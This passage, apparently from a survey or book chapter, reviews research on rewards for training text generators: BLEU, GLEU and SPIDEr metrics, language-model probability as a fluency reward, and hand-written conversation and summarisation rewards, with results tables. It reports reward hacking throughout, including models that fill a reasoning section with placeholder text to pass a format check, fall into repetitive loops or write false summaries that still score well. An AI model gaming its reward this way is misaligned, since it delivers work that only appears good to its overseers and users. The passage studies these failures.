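The reward was GLEU, a relative of BLEU designed for single sentences. It counts all matching sequences of one to four tokens, divides that count separately by the number of sequences in the output and the number in the reference, and takes the smaller result. The sensible bridge translation has 20 matches, with 30 sequences in the output and 38 in the reference, so it scores 20/38, or 0.53. The model generated 15 samples for each source sentence, and their average reward was the baseline. As in the summarisation experiment, a likelihood term helped keep training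 stable.

For single models, the reinforcement learning stage raised BLEU from 38.95 to 39.92 on English–French but lowered it from 24.67 to 24.60 on English–German. Google then combined eight English–French models and asked people fluent in both languages to rate 500 translations from 0 to 6.

| English–French system | BLEU | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural, before reinforcement learning | 40.35 | 4.46 |
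| Neural, after reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translation | – | 4.82 |

The neural system scored 3.35 BLEU points and 0.59 rating points higher than the phrase-based one. At that rate, the 0.81 BLEU points gained from reinforcement learning would have raised the rating by about 0.14 points, but the rating did not rise. The researchers offered three possible explanations: the sample was small, the BLEU gain was too slight for raters to notice, or BLEU did not match quality as people perceive it. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, and because of this doubt Google left reinforcement learning out of its experiments on production data. Unlike the ROUGE-trained summariser, this system did not get visibly worse, so the result is much weaker evidence of reward hacking.

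In one case, image captioning, training on metrics did help readers. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr*, started with SPICE, a metric that parses a caption into objects, attributes and relations and compares them with those in the reference captions. SPICE agreed with human ratings better than any other captioning metric of the time, but it largely ignores grammar. A model trained on it described a picture of a fire engine as a bus "on a street with a bus on the street with a bus".

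Liu and colleagues concluded that a good metric has to give high scores to captions that people like, and only to those. SPICE gave high scores to captions that people liked, but also to captions that they didn't.

Their remedy was SPIDEr, an equal mixture of SPICE and CIDEr, in which CIDEr penalises unnatural phrasing. They compared a model trained on SPIDEr with one trained on a weighted mix of the standard metrics, including BLEU and ROUGE. Three people rated each caption for 492 images. The SPIDEr model had lower scores on every standard metric, but the share of its captions rated at least "okay" was 4 percentage points higher. Both models did significantly better than a model trained with maximum likelihood, which reached 38 percent. Human-written captions reached 87 percent, far above any of the models.

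### Did the reward teach the models anything?

The Google result raised the possibility that training with a BLEU reward might improve only BLEU scores. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) suspected that even the BLEU gains might have little to do with the reward. They trained a German–English translator with a BLEU reward, and its score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every output, the score rose almost as much, to 30.72.

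A constant reward can change a model because every update makes the sampled word more likely. Suppose the model gives one next word a probability of 0.9. Nine times in ten, it samples that word, and the update raises the word's score slightly. One time in ten, it samples a different word, and the update lowers the first word's score by nine times as much. These changes cancel on average, but training rarely visits the same context more than a handful of times, so in most contexts only the increase happens. Likely words become even more likely, and earlier work on language models had found that sharpening the distribution in this way can improve results by itself.

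Choshen and colleagues also simulated how quickly a useful reward could raise the right word's probability. They gave the best word a reward of 2, ten initially likely words a reward of 1, and the rest of a 30,715-token vocabulary a reward of 0. Within 100,000 steps, the best word became the most probable only if it had started in second place. If it started below fourth place, its probability hardly changed even after a million steps. In their real translation model, when the model's first choice was wrong, the right word was in fourth place or lower about half the time.

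Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, replied with experiments in two settings. In one, they continued training on the same collection of talks that the model had already learned from. Gains were small, about half a BLEU point at best, and this may be why a constant reward had looked competitive. In the other, they took a model trained on different material and adapted it to the talks. There the choice of reward made a large difference:

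| Adapting to a new domain | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Before adaptation | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward, plain policy gradient | 22.62 |
| BLEU reward, best policy-gradient setting | 24.86 |
| BLEU reward, minimum risk training | 27.08 |
| Maximum likelihood on the references | 29.38 |

Minimum risk training compares several sampled translations of each sentence, in this case five. The constant reward made the distribution more peaked than any of the BLEU rewards did but didn't improve the score, so peakedness can't explain the gains. Subtracting a baseline helped because it lets the update lower the probability of bad samples as well as raise the probability of good ones. It also moved more correct words up from low ranks.

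The reply shows that a reward can teach a translation model when the model still has something to learn and the training method explores enough. Kiegeland and Kreutzer agreed that gains mostly vanish on data the model already knows, and that none of these methods would work from a random start. But both sides measured success in BLEU, so we don't know whether readers would have preferred the results. Google's system may have avoided deteriorating partly because its training method could barely change the model's choices, which left little chance to exploit the metric.

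### BLEU as a reward for large language models

By 2025, both the starting models and the training methods were much stronger. *MT-R1-Zero* (Feng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) trained general language models to translate between English and Chinese using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO is a policy-gradient method whose baseline is the average reward of a group of outputs for the same prompt. *MT-R1-Zero* used groups of eight and left out the KL penalty.

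They compared BLEU with COMETKiwi, a model trained on human quality ratings that scores a translation against its source without a reference. A third version added the two scores. They also measured XCOMET, another learned metric, which none of the runs used as a reward. These are the results for a model with 7 billion parameters, translating Chinese into English:

| Reward | BLEU | COMETKiwi | XCOMET |
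|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 18.23 | 68.27 | 84.99 |
| BLEU | 23.56 | 65.35 | 82.12 |
| COMETKiwi | 16.62 | 71.66 | 86.07 |
| Both | 23.98 | 70.81 | 86.17 |

Training on BLEU raised BLEU by more than five points but lowered both learned metrics. Training on COMETKiwi raised both learned metrics but lowered BLEU. Combining the two rewards improved all three metrics and gave a slightly higher BLEU score than training on BLEU alone. Feng and colleagues observed that the BLEU-trained model translated more literally, while the COMETKiwi-trained model stayed closer to the meaning but departed more from the reference's wording.

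For translation from English to Chinese, however, the BLEU reward raised all three metrics, though the learned ones only slightly. It also raised all three for a 3-billion-parameter model that translated into English and had started with much lower scores. A BLEU reward seems able to improve a weak model a good deal while making a competent one worse. But this comparison rests on automatic metrics, and XCOMET is too closely related to COMETKiwi to be a fully independent check on the COMETKiwi reward.

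The same experiment produced a simpler hack. Part of the reward depended on the model putting its reasoning between two markers before translating. Some Llama and Tower models learned to put minimal or placeholder text there, which satisfied the format check without any reasoning.

Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, tried BLEU on general instruction following, a task for which it seems even less suitable because a request may have many good answers. They first checked how often the chatbot response with the higher BLEU score, out of two, was the one users had preferred. With five reference answers written by other language models, the two matched in 74.2 percent of cases, a few points below the rate for a large reward model trained on human preferences. Always choosing the longer response matched users' preferences in 65.1 percent of cases.

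They then trained three models with GRPO on 5,000 prompts, most of them writing tasks, for which the starting model's answers had especially low BLEU scores. A language model graded the results on four benchmarks. The averages for two of the models were:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 |
| Maximum likelihood on the references | 40.0 | 32.2 |
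| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 |

The random reward is a useful control given the dispute over translation. It brought little or no benefit, so the BLEU scores must have contained information the models could learn from. On the third model, Llama-3.1-8B, BLEU did slightly better than the reward model but slightly worse than maximum likelihood.

The evidence from human readers is more limited. Two of the paper's co-authors compared 120 pairs of answers from the 7-billion-parameter models without knowing which model had written which answer. One judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5 percent of cases, and the other in 52.5 percent. Those figures include ties, so the second person strictly preferred the answer from the model trained with a reward model in 47.5 percent of cases. The comparison supports the claim that the two kinds of training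 gave roughly similar results, but it could easily miss a moderate difference.

The 7-billion-parameter model trained on BLEU also began 27 percent of its answers with "Certainly!", a word found in fewer than 1 percent of the references. Because the word would rarely match a reference, Chang and colleagues thought reward hacking unlikely and suggested that training had amplified a habit already latent in the model. This resembles the peaking that Choshen and colleagues described, in which training strengthens a tendency that earns no extra reward.

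### Why a crude metric can be enough

BLEU cannot identify a good answer, but GRPO uses it only to rank a few answers to the same prompt. When a capable language model writes all of them, most are fluent and relevant. The scrambled sentences that expose BLEU's worst faults are rare, so the ranking depends more on whether an answer contains the expected facts and has the expected form. Chang and colleagues give the example of a request for the world's population in 2000, answered in both Ukrainian and English. The response with the correct figure of 6.1 billion and a heading for each language scored 0.18, and one with wrong figures scored 0.10.

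How closely BLEU matches users' preferences depends on the references. When a strong model such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a single reference answer, BLEU matched them in more than 72 percent of cases. With references from a very small model, the figure fell to 60.9 percent, lower than that for always choosing the longer answer. Much of the judgement about quality therefore comes from whoever wrote the reference, and BLEU only roughly approximates it.

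Unlike the hill-climbing program, the policy also doesn't have access to the reference while it writes, so it has to learn behaviors that raise the score across many prompts. Some of these improve the summary, such as copying important facts, but others only raise the score, such as adding likely words to the end. Hiding the reference therefore limits reward hacking but doesn't prevent it.

BLEUBERI's training was a single pass through 5,000 prompts, so the experiment doesn't show what a much longer run would do. The metric also remained poor at scoring mathematics, probably because two correct solutions can express the same result in different symbols. And before training, a person or a stronger model has to write a good reference for every prompt.

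## Language-model probability as a fluency reward

BLEU and ROUGE measure grammar only indirectly, as the ROUGE-trained summariser's broken sentences showed. Researchers therefore wanted a separate fluency reward that a computer could calculate without a reference text. A common choice was the probability a language model assigns to the generated text.

### Why fluency is hard to write down

A fluent text is grammatical and sounds natural to people who speak the language. Grammar is hard to capture in hand-written rules. For example, a rule that every sentence must contain a verb would reject "No entry" and accept "The bridge closes the council". Naturalness is even harder to capture because it depends on thousands of small preferences. No rule of grammar explains why English speakers say "heavy traffic" and "strong tea" but not "strong traffic" or "heavy tea".

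A language model learns many of these preferences from examples. Its training text contains "heavy traffic" far more often than "strong traffic", so it gives "traffic" a higher probability after "heavy" than after "strong". An early paper, *Sentence Simplification with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), used the length-adjusted probability of each output under a language model trained on simple sentences as part of its reward.

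Kann, Rothe and Filippova (2018), in *Sentence-Level Fluency Evaluation*, tested how well such a score matches human judgement. On a set of compressed sentences, it correlated with people's fluency ratings significantly better than ROUGE did, although ROUGE also used human-written references. Their score, SLOR, makes an allowance for rare words:

$$\text{SLOR}(y) = \frac{1}{T}\Big(\log p(y) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_u(y_t)\Big),$$

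where $p(y)$ is the probability of the whole sentence and $p_u(y_t)$ is the probability of each word out of context. A sentence that names an obscure town has a low probability however well it reads, and the subtraction corrects for this. *Keep Calm and Switch On!* (2019) later adapted the formula to count characters instead of words.

### From a probability to a reward

The simplest score is the total log-probability, the sum of $\log p(y_t \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$ over all tokens. Every term is negative, so each extra token lowers the total. Dividing by the number of tokens $T$ gives an average that doesn't fall automatically with length. Perplexity is another way to express the same average:

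$$\text{PPL}(y) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})\Big).$$

A perplexity of 5 means that the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among five equally likely options.

Lower perplexity means more predictable text, so a fluency reward has to rise as perplexity falls. *Exploring Question-Specific Rewards for Generating Deep Questions* (Xie, Pan et al., 2020) uses negative perplexity. *Towards Facilitating Empathic Conversations in Online Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Lin et al., 2021) uses inverse perplexity, $p(y)^{1/T}$, for a system that rewrites replies to be more empathic.

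Negative perplexity and inverse perplexity rank texts in the same order but give different amounts of reward for the same improvement. Lowering perplexity from 100 to 50 adds 50 points to the negative form and only 0.01 to the inverse form. Lowering it from 5 to 1.55 adds 3.45 points to the negative form and about 0.44 to the inverse form. The negative form therefore mostly pushes a policy away from badly broken text, while the inverse form gives the largest gains for making predictable text even more predictable.

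*Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Unsupervised Controlled Text Generation* (Upadhyay, Sudhakar and Maheswaran, 2022) gave each token its own reward, equal to the probability $p(y_t \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$. This avoids giving the same credit to the good and bad parts of a sentence.

The three texts in this table are invented to show how the formulas can go wrong.

| Invented text | Probability of each token | Total log-probability | Perplexity | Average token probability |
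|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sentence, ten tokens | 0.2 | −16.1 | 5.00 | 0.20 |
| Fragment, three tokens | 0.1 | −6.9 | 10.00 | 0.10 |
| Five-token phrase, then repeated three times | 0.2 at first, 0.95 in the repeats | −8.8 | 1.55 | 0.76 |

The fragment has the best total, and the loop has the best perplexity and average token probability. The ordinary sentence doesn't rank first under any of the formulas. The loop scores well because 15 of its 20 tokens are copies that a language model can easily predict. Its perplexity is $(0.2^5 \times 0.95^{15})^{-1/20}$, or about 1.55.

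### Totals favour empty translations

Translation systems of the 2010s usually used beam search to look for a probable output. Beam search keeps a fixed number of the best partial translations and extends each by one token at a time. Several groups noticed that keeping more partial translations made the final ones worse, an effect that *If beam search is the answer, what was the question?* (2020) calls the "beam search curse".

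Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found the most probable translation of all 2,169 sentences in an English–German test set. Adding a token always lowers the total log-probability, so their program could safely discard any partial translation that scored below the best complete one so far.

| Search method | BLEU | Length relative to reference | Empty translations |
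|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, ten candidates | 30.3 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0.06 | 51.8% |

The model's most probable translation was empty for more than half of the sentences. Beam search missed the most probable translation in 57.7 percent of cases, and its output was usable partly because of those misses.

An empty translation can score highest even when the model gives it a low probability. Suppose the model gives each token of a good 20-token translation a probability of 0.7. The whole translation then has a probability of 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008, so an empty translation with a probability of 0.001 scores higher. At 40 tokens, the good translation's probability falls below one in a million. This fits the finding that the best-scoring translation was empty for almost every source sentence of more than 40 tokens.

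A larger and better model still gave the empty translation the highest probability for 25.8 percent of the sentences. Requiring the output to be at least a quarter as long as the source mostly replaced empty translations with very short ones. Length normalisation, which divides the total by the number of tokens, worked much better. On the half of the test set where the slower search was practical, it raised the BLEU score of exact search from 27.2 to 36.4 and brought the output to 1.03 times the reference length. Ordinary beam search without normalisation still scored slightly higher, at 37.0.

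Averaging therefore fixed most of the problem in translation, where the source sentence largely determines what the output should contain. The content of a story or a chatbot's reply is much less constrained.

### Averages favour loops

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, had the language model GPT-2 Large continue the openings of web documents. They generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each of several methods and computed the passages' perplexity under the same model. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

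| Text | Perplexity | Repetitive passages |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Most probable token every time (greedy) | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Sampling from all tokens | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Nucleus sampling | 13.13 | 0.36% |

Searching for high probability gave text that was far more predictable and repetitive than human writing. In one example, beam search continued a story about unicorns in the Andes by repeating the name of a Mexican university until the text ended. Sampling from all tokens made the text too unpredictable, because thousands of tokens that are each unlikely have a considerable combined chance of being chosen. Nucleus sampling draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, here 95 percent. Its text came close to human writing in both predictability and repetition, and it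 did best on a score that combined human ratings with a statistical test of diversity.

The probability of human text also varied much more from word to word. People rarely write many highly predictable words in a row before using one that carries new information. Holtzman and colleagues suggested that this is a basic property of language, since people avoid stating the obvious. They concluded that generated text should have about the same perplexity as human text, not the lowest possible. A reward based on this would penalize perplexity both above and below a target value.

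Language models assign high probability to loops because they learn to copy from earlier text. Copying is generally useful, since names and set phrases recur in real documents. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured the side effect by feeding a model repeated copies of a sentence. After a single copy, more than 90 percent of the sentence's tokens had become more probable, and further copies raised the probabilities until they levelled off. This happened even with sentences made of random words. In Wikipedia text, by contrast, only 0.02 percent of sentences immediately repeat the one before.

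Xu and colleagues reduced the effect by training the model on artificially repeated sentences, with a loss that made each further copy less probable. Such a model might also be a safer source of rewards, though they used it only to generate text.

In *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) tested how repetition affects the perplexity of good writing. They took 2,786 passages from Wikipedia articles and repeated the last ten tokens of each. Average perplexity fell from 412 to 36 after one repeat and to 4.8 after twelve. A few very short passages with enormous perplexities inflate the first average, but one repeat raised the perplexity of only 2.4 percent of the passages, and three repeats raised it for none.

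The same experiments showed two smaller faults. Averaging does not fully remove the effect of length, because the first tokens of a text have little context to make them predictable. Two sentences about the emperor Nero had perplexities of 77 and 188 separately but 61 when joined. Removing the last punctuation mark from each passage, which hardly bothers a reader, raised average perplexity from 169 to 280.

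A text can also score well without repeating itself exactly. He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, collected the most frequent four-word sequences in Wikipedia articles and strung them together at random. Real paragraphs had a perplexity of 25.6. Random strings built from the 100 most frequent sequences scored better, at 18.2, and those built from the top ten scored 4.5. The last words of each sequence were easy to predict from the first ones, which outweighed the lack of connection between sequences.

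Using SLOR as the reward would probably make loops more attractive. A word with a probability of 0.95 inside a loop contributes 2.9 to the sum if its probability out of context is 0.05, but 9.2 if that probability is 0.0001. The best-scoring loop would therefore repeat rare words. SLOR's good correlation with human ratings is compatible with this, because the compressed sentences in that test presumably contained few loops.

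Newer language models have the same weakness. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) used Llama 3.1 8B to score text from models whose internal workings the researchers had altered. Incoherent, highly repetitive answers could have low perplexity, and the researchers concluded that the results meant little. Work from October 2026 still scores text with GPT-2 Large, but adds other checks. *RangeSWA* (2026) also measures repeated four-word sequences and vocabulary diversity, and crosses out some results when diversity is too low. *Diffusion Language Models as Open Quantum Systems* (2026) reports perplexity alongside a grammar classifier and a repetition measure.

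### Training a policy on probability

Maximum-likelihood training also raises log-probabilities, but those of different texts. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{human}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y)\big],$$

the log-probability that the policy gives to texts people wrote. A likelihood reward maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\log p_{\text{LM}}(y)\big],$$

the log-probability that a fixed language model gives to texts the policy wrote.

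Suppose people continue a sentence in three ways, 50, 30 and 20 percent of the time, and the fixed model has learned these shares. Maximum-likelihood training works best if the policy matches them, because giving any of the three a probability near zero would be very costly. With the likelihood reward, a policy that matches the shares earns −1.03 on average, and a policy that always writes the most common continuation earns −0.69. The reward is therefore highest for a policy that writes a single text for each prompt, the one that an exact search would find. (A KL penalty counteracts this narrowing.)

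The token-level reward leads to a similar result. Matching the shares earns an average of 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38 per token, while always choosing the most probable token earns 0.5. Upadhyay and colleagues credited each token only with its own reward and ignored its effect on later ones, so if this were the only reward, the best policy would always choose the most probable token. That method left 74 percent of GPT-2's passages in a loop. The researchers also rewarded style and content, which could favor other tokens.

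Mesgar, Simpson and Gurevych (2020), in *Improving Factual Consistency Between a Response and Persona Facts*, measured what happens when a policy has no such reasons. They trained a chatbot to speak as a person described by a few facts, such as "i work as a car salesman". Their fluency reward was

$$R = \frac{\alpha - \text{NLL}(y)}{\alpha},$$

where NLL is the average negative log-probability per token and $\alpha$ was 4. The full reward combined this with terms for agreement with the facts, relevance to the previous message and lack of repetition, but they also trained versions on each term alone. A classifier then judged whether each reply agreed with the facts, contradicted them or was neutral. The last column measures the words shared with a human reply.

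| Reward | Perplexity | Agrees with a fact | Neutral | Word overlap (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model probability only | 4.76 | 0.46% | 99.35% | 12.77 |
| Repetition penalty only | 21.35 | 3.53% | 95.90% | 17.91 |
| All four terms | 12.36 | 14.14% | 84.54% | 20.75 |

The version trained only on probability had the lowest perplexity and the least overlap with human replies, and it almost never mentioned anything about the person it was playing. Mesgar and colleagues give "I don't know" as an example of a generic but highly fluent reply. Loops were less of a problem, perhaps because replies were limited to 20 tokens. About 12 percent of the tokens from the probability-only version were repeats, compared with 10 percent for the version trained on the full reward.

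The classifier overstates how empty the replies were. In a separate test of the full system, it labeled 83 percent of replies neutral, while human judges labeled only 33 percent neutral. The difference between the rewards is still large, and the word-overlap score differs in the same direction. These results are good evidence that the replies became generic but weaker evidence of how they read, because no one rated the probability-only version by hand.

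Xie and colleagues tested separate rewards for fluency, relevance and answerability in a program that writes questions about a document, and used human ratings to study them. Training on negative perplexity alone raised BLEU from 13.5 to 15.2 but lowered METEOR, another overlap metric, from 21.4 to 19.5. Higher automatic scores did not guarantee better questions. Only rewards that agreed well with human judgement, such as relevance, led to real improvement.

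The reward in Sharma's empathy system also favored repetitive loops. Its fluency term, inverse perplexity, had a weight of 10, compared with 1 for the change in empathy. Lowering perplexity from 7.4 to 1.5 would have added about 5.3 to the total reward, while the finished system improved empathy by only 1.6 points on average. Training did not produce this looping. Perplexity was 7.19 before reinforcement learning and 7.36 afterwards, possibly because the policy started far from any loop and rarely sampled one. The reward also included terms for coherence and for relevance to the original post, since Sharma and colleagues expected that fluency alone would allow disconnected sentences and stock phrases such as "I understand how you feel".

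The choice of scorer can also bias results. He et al. fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-2 and scored the text each model generated. When the original small model was the scorer, the small generator had the lowest (best) perplexity, 21.1 compared with 24.4 for the large one. When the scorer was OPT-2.7b, a separate and larger model, the order reversed, with 24.2 for the small generator and 17.2 for the large one. This matters for rewards because the policy and scorer often come from the same family, as in Sharma's system, where both were versions of GPT-2. A policy can then earn a high score partly by retaining patterns it shares with its scorer.

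### Classifiers that separate human from machine text

A fixed language model also stays the same while the policy learns its weaknesses. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *Keep it Simple*, give altered capitalisation as an example of a trick that a text simplifier can learn. They therefore added a discriminator, a classifier that estimates the probability that a person wrote a paragraph:

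$$D(y) = p(\text{human-written} \mid y).$$

During training, the program saved the simplifier's outputs and the original news paragraphs. Whenever it had 2,000 examples, it retrained the classifier to tell the two apart. If a trick worked against one version of the classifier, the next version would learn to treat it as a sign of machine writing.

This prevents a policy from relying on one trick indefinitely, but it also makes the reward measure how human the text looks. A classifier can use any difference between human and generated text, including ones that don't affect quality, so a clumsy paragraph that looks human can score higher than a clear one that doesn't. In this system, the human examples were the original, complicated paragraphs, so the discriminator may have penalized some of the simplification that other parts of the reward encouraged.

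Adversarial training of this kind had a mixed record in text generation. According to Holtzman and colleagues, earlier studies had found that it did no better than ordinary language modeling on quality and diversity together. Laban's discriminator was only one part of a larger reward, so those results don't show that it was useless.

### Probability as a floor

The failures so far come from rewarding ever higher probability, but removing the reward altogether causes a different problem. When Laban and colleagues trained their simplifier without its fluency terms, it learned to score well on simplicity by chopping sentences into pieces such as "NASA's Curiosity rover. celebrated." Language models give such text a low probability, so they can at least screen it out.

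Their language-model reward does this with a limit. With $\text{LM}$ for average log-probability, $x$ for the original paragraph and $y$ for the simplified one, the score is

$$1 - \frac{\text{LM}(x) - \text{LM}(y)}{1.3},$$

cut off below 0 and above 1. If the original has a perplexity of 20, any output with a perplexity of 20 or less gets the full score. An output at 40 gets 0.47, and one at about 73 or more gets nothing. The policy gains nothing from making the text more predictable than the original. A loop would still pass, however, so other parts of the reward have to catch it, including a limit on length and a test of how much of the original content survives. People who read the finished system's simplifications completed a comprehension task 18 percent faster than people who read the originals, with no loss of accuracy.

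Human raters have also preferred other systems trained with a probability reward. Upadhyay and colleagues trained models to change the sentiment of Yelp reviews or the formality of answers from an online forum. For the strongest starting model, reinforcement learning raised online workers' average fluency rating, on a scale of 1 to 5, from 3.87 to 4.64 on reviews and from 3.17 to 4.40 on forum answers. These gains are large, but the reward also covered style and content, and no version left out only the fluency term, so its contribution can't be isolated. In Mesgar's study, the full reward raised judges' ratings of the replies' plausibility from 3.33 to 3.50 out of 5, which at least shows that training did not damage the language.

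A text can meet a minimum standard of fluency without being well written. In Sharma's study, graduate students in clinical psychology compared replies from the trained system with those from DialoGPT, an existing chatbot. They judged DialoGPT more fluent, although its perplexity was worse (8.65 compared with 7.36). But many of DialoGPT's replies began with "I'm sorry you" and continued with "I hope you", and the judges found the trained system more empathic and more specific. They preferred rewrites by human experts to the trained system's replies in about 80 to 90 percent of comparisons, for fluency, empathy and specificity.

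Upadhyay's study shows the gap between probability and good writing most directly, because it includes both measures for the same sets of rewrites.

| Rewrites | Perplexity | Human fluency rating |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews, by the trained model | 40.5 | 4.24 |
| Reviews, by people | 57.7 | 4.61 |
| Forum answers, by the trained model | 27.9 | 4.10 |
| Forum answers, by people | 91.9 | 4.42 |

In both tasks, people's rewrites were less predictable and received higher fluency ratings. A policy that already wrote as well as these people could still increase a perplexity reward by replacing less expected words with more common ones.

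## Rewards built by adding hand-written terms

A language model's probability measures fluency at best, so designers who used it as a reward usually added terms for other qualities. They listed the qualities of a good text, wrote a formula for each and combined the results, most often as a weighted sum. Each formula is a proxy with its own faults, and the weights determine how much of one quality a policy can trade for another.

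### A formula for good conversation

Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, used this method on a chatbot that had learned from film and television subtitles. Chatbots trained by maximum likelihood often answered "I don't know", which fits almost any question but ends the conversation. Li and colleagues had two copies of their chatbot talk to each other for up to five turns. A reward scored every turn, and training made turns more likely if they led to a high total. The reward for a turn $a$ was

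$$r(a) = 0.25\,r_1 + 0.25\,r_2 + 0.5\,r_3.$$

The term $r_1$ stands for ease of answering, and its purpose was to prevent dead ends:

$$r_1 = -\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\frac{1}{|s|}\log p(s \mid a).$$

Here $S$ is a hand-written list of eight dull replies, such as "I have no idea", $|s|$ is the number of tokens in a reply, and $p$ comes from a fixed chatbot trained by maximum likelihood. A turn scores well if that chatbot is unlikely to answer it with a listed reply. Li and colleagues expected the list to cover other dull replies too, because the model represents similar sentences in similar ways. Ending a turn with a question is an easy way to raise the score. Questions often help a conversation, but the formula does not limit them, and the chatbot trained on this reward tended to end its turns with one. When asked its age, it answered "I'm 16, why are you asking?" where an earlier model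 had answered "I'm 16."

The term $r_2$, information flow, was meant to stop a speaker from repeating itself. It is $-\log\cos(h_i, h_{i+1})$, where $h_i$ and $h_{i+1}$ are the network's vectors for two consecutive turns by the same speaker. Identical turns have a cosine of 1 and get a reward of 0. A cosine of 0.5 gives 0.69, and one of 0.01 gives 4.6. The reward keeps rising as the turns become less related, so a sudden change of subject earns more than a natural follow-up. The trained chatbot sometimes drifted to a less relevant topic.

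This term also compares only consecutive turns by the same speaker. In one simulated conversation, two speakers repeated a cycle of three lines: "How old are you?", "Twelve. What's your name?" and "Daniel." Because they alternated through three lines, neither said the same thing twice in a row, and the penalty didn't apply.

The term $r_3$, coherence, was there to stop replies that scored well on the other two but were ungrammatical or off the point. With $m$ for the message and $c$ for the last two turns, including $m$,

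$$r_3 = \frac{1}{|a|}\log p(a \mid c) + \frac{1}{|m|}\log p_{\text{back}}(m \mid a).$$

The first part is the probability of the reply in its context. The second part comes from a model trained in reverse, to predict the message from the reply. "I don't know" scores badly on this part because it gives almost no clue to the message, while a reply that repeats the message scores very well. The comparison system in the paper chose its replies by this mutual information score alone, and in one sample two copies of it said "See you later" to each other until the sample ended.

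Three judges per item compared the new chatbot with that system.

| What the judges compared | New chatbot better | Worse | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single replies, overall quality | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| Single replies, ease of answering | 52% | 23% | 25% |
| Five-turn conversations, overall quality | 72% | 12% | 16% |

People clearly preferred the longer conversations, so this hand-written reward improved what it was meant to improve. The single replies were hardly better. The judged conversations were no longer than the ones in training, so the ratings don't cover anything after the fifth turn.

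The automatic results are weaker evidence. Simulated conversations lasted 4.48 turns on average, compared with 3.40 for the mutual information system and 2.68 for the maximum-likelihood chatbot. But a conversation counted as over when a speaker used one of eight dull phrases or mostly repeated its own previous turn. The reward penalised nearly the same things, so the longer conversations mainly show that training raised the reward.

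The paper includes two sample conversations from the new chatbot. In both, a speaker eventually says "I don't know what you are talking about", which is on the list of dull replies. One conversation ends there and the other ends a turn later. The formula for $r_1$ may partly explain why the dull reply still appears. It penalises a turn that is likely to receive a dull reply, so a dull turn loses reward only if the reply to it would probably be dull too.

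Li and colleagues wrote that a manual reward "can't possibly cover the crucial aspects that define an ideal conversation" and that rewards from people would be better. Three years later, Cuayáhuitl, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Ensemble-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Chatbots*, still found no clear best reward for chatbots. They rewarded replies that people had made in recorded conversations and penalized replies drawn at random, rather than listing the qualities of a good conversation.

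### Guard rules written after each failure

Laban, Hsi and colleagues (2021), in *The Summary Loop*, trained a news summariser without human-written summaries. To measure how much of an article a summary covered, they blanked out every occurrence of the article's 15 most distinctive words. Another model then tried to fill the blanks, once with the summary and once without it. The coverage score was the share of blanks it filled correctly with the summary minus the share it filled correctly without it. Even without a summary, the model could fill about a third of the blanks correctly. The reward was five times the coverage score plus a fluency score based on language-model probability.

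During training, the summariser learned several ways to earn this reward with bad summaries. The researchers wrote a rule against each one, and a summary that broke a rule lost 2 points.

| Fault seen in training | Guard rule |
|---|---|
| Repeated phrases | No three-word sequence may occur twice |
| Sentences cut off at the length limit | The summary must finish with an end marker |
| One sentence pattern for every article | No word may occur at the same position in more than half of the last 100 summaries |

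The summariser filled the sentence pattern "X talks with Y about the Z" with names and key words from the article. Each sentence earned a small amount of coverage, but the sentences were often false.

The rules worked on the faults they described, but other faults remained. The finished models broke any given rule in 2 to 5 percent of summaries. The first author labelled 200 summaries without knowing which system had written them, and found that 24 percent of this system's summaries contradicted the article and 18 percent contained a badly formed sentence. One summary claimed that couples were opting for religious ceremonies, when the article reported that these had fallen out of favour. A word like "religious" can help to fill a blank whether the claim around it is true or reversed.

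The reward had no term that could reduce these errors, and the system's summaries scored slightly higher on average than human-written ones on both coverage (0.404 against 0.392) and fluency (0.627 against 0.612). The reward may not have caused the errors, since two systems trained on human summaries also contradicted the article, in 11 and 31 percent of cases.

To keep the text simplifier in *Keep it Simple* accurate, a rule sets the reward to zero if the output contains a name that the original doesn't. Laban and colleagues describe this rule as rudimentary. It rejects a correct change from "La Paz" to "Bolivia", and it misses any false statement that adds no new name. In one output, "54 were held virtually" became "54 were held mostly", presumably because "virtually" can also mean "mostly". A baseline trained on human simplifications made the same mistake, so here too the reward failed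 to prevent the mistake rather than causing it.

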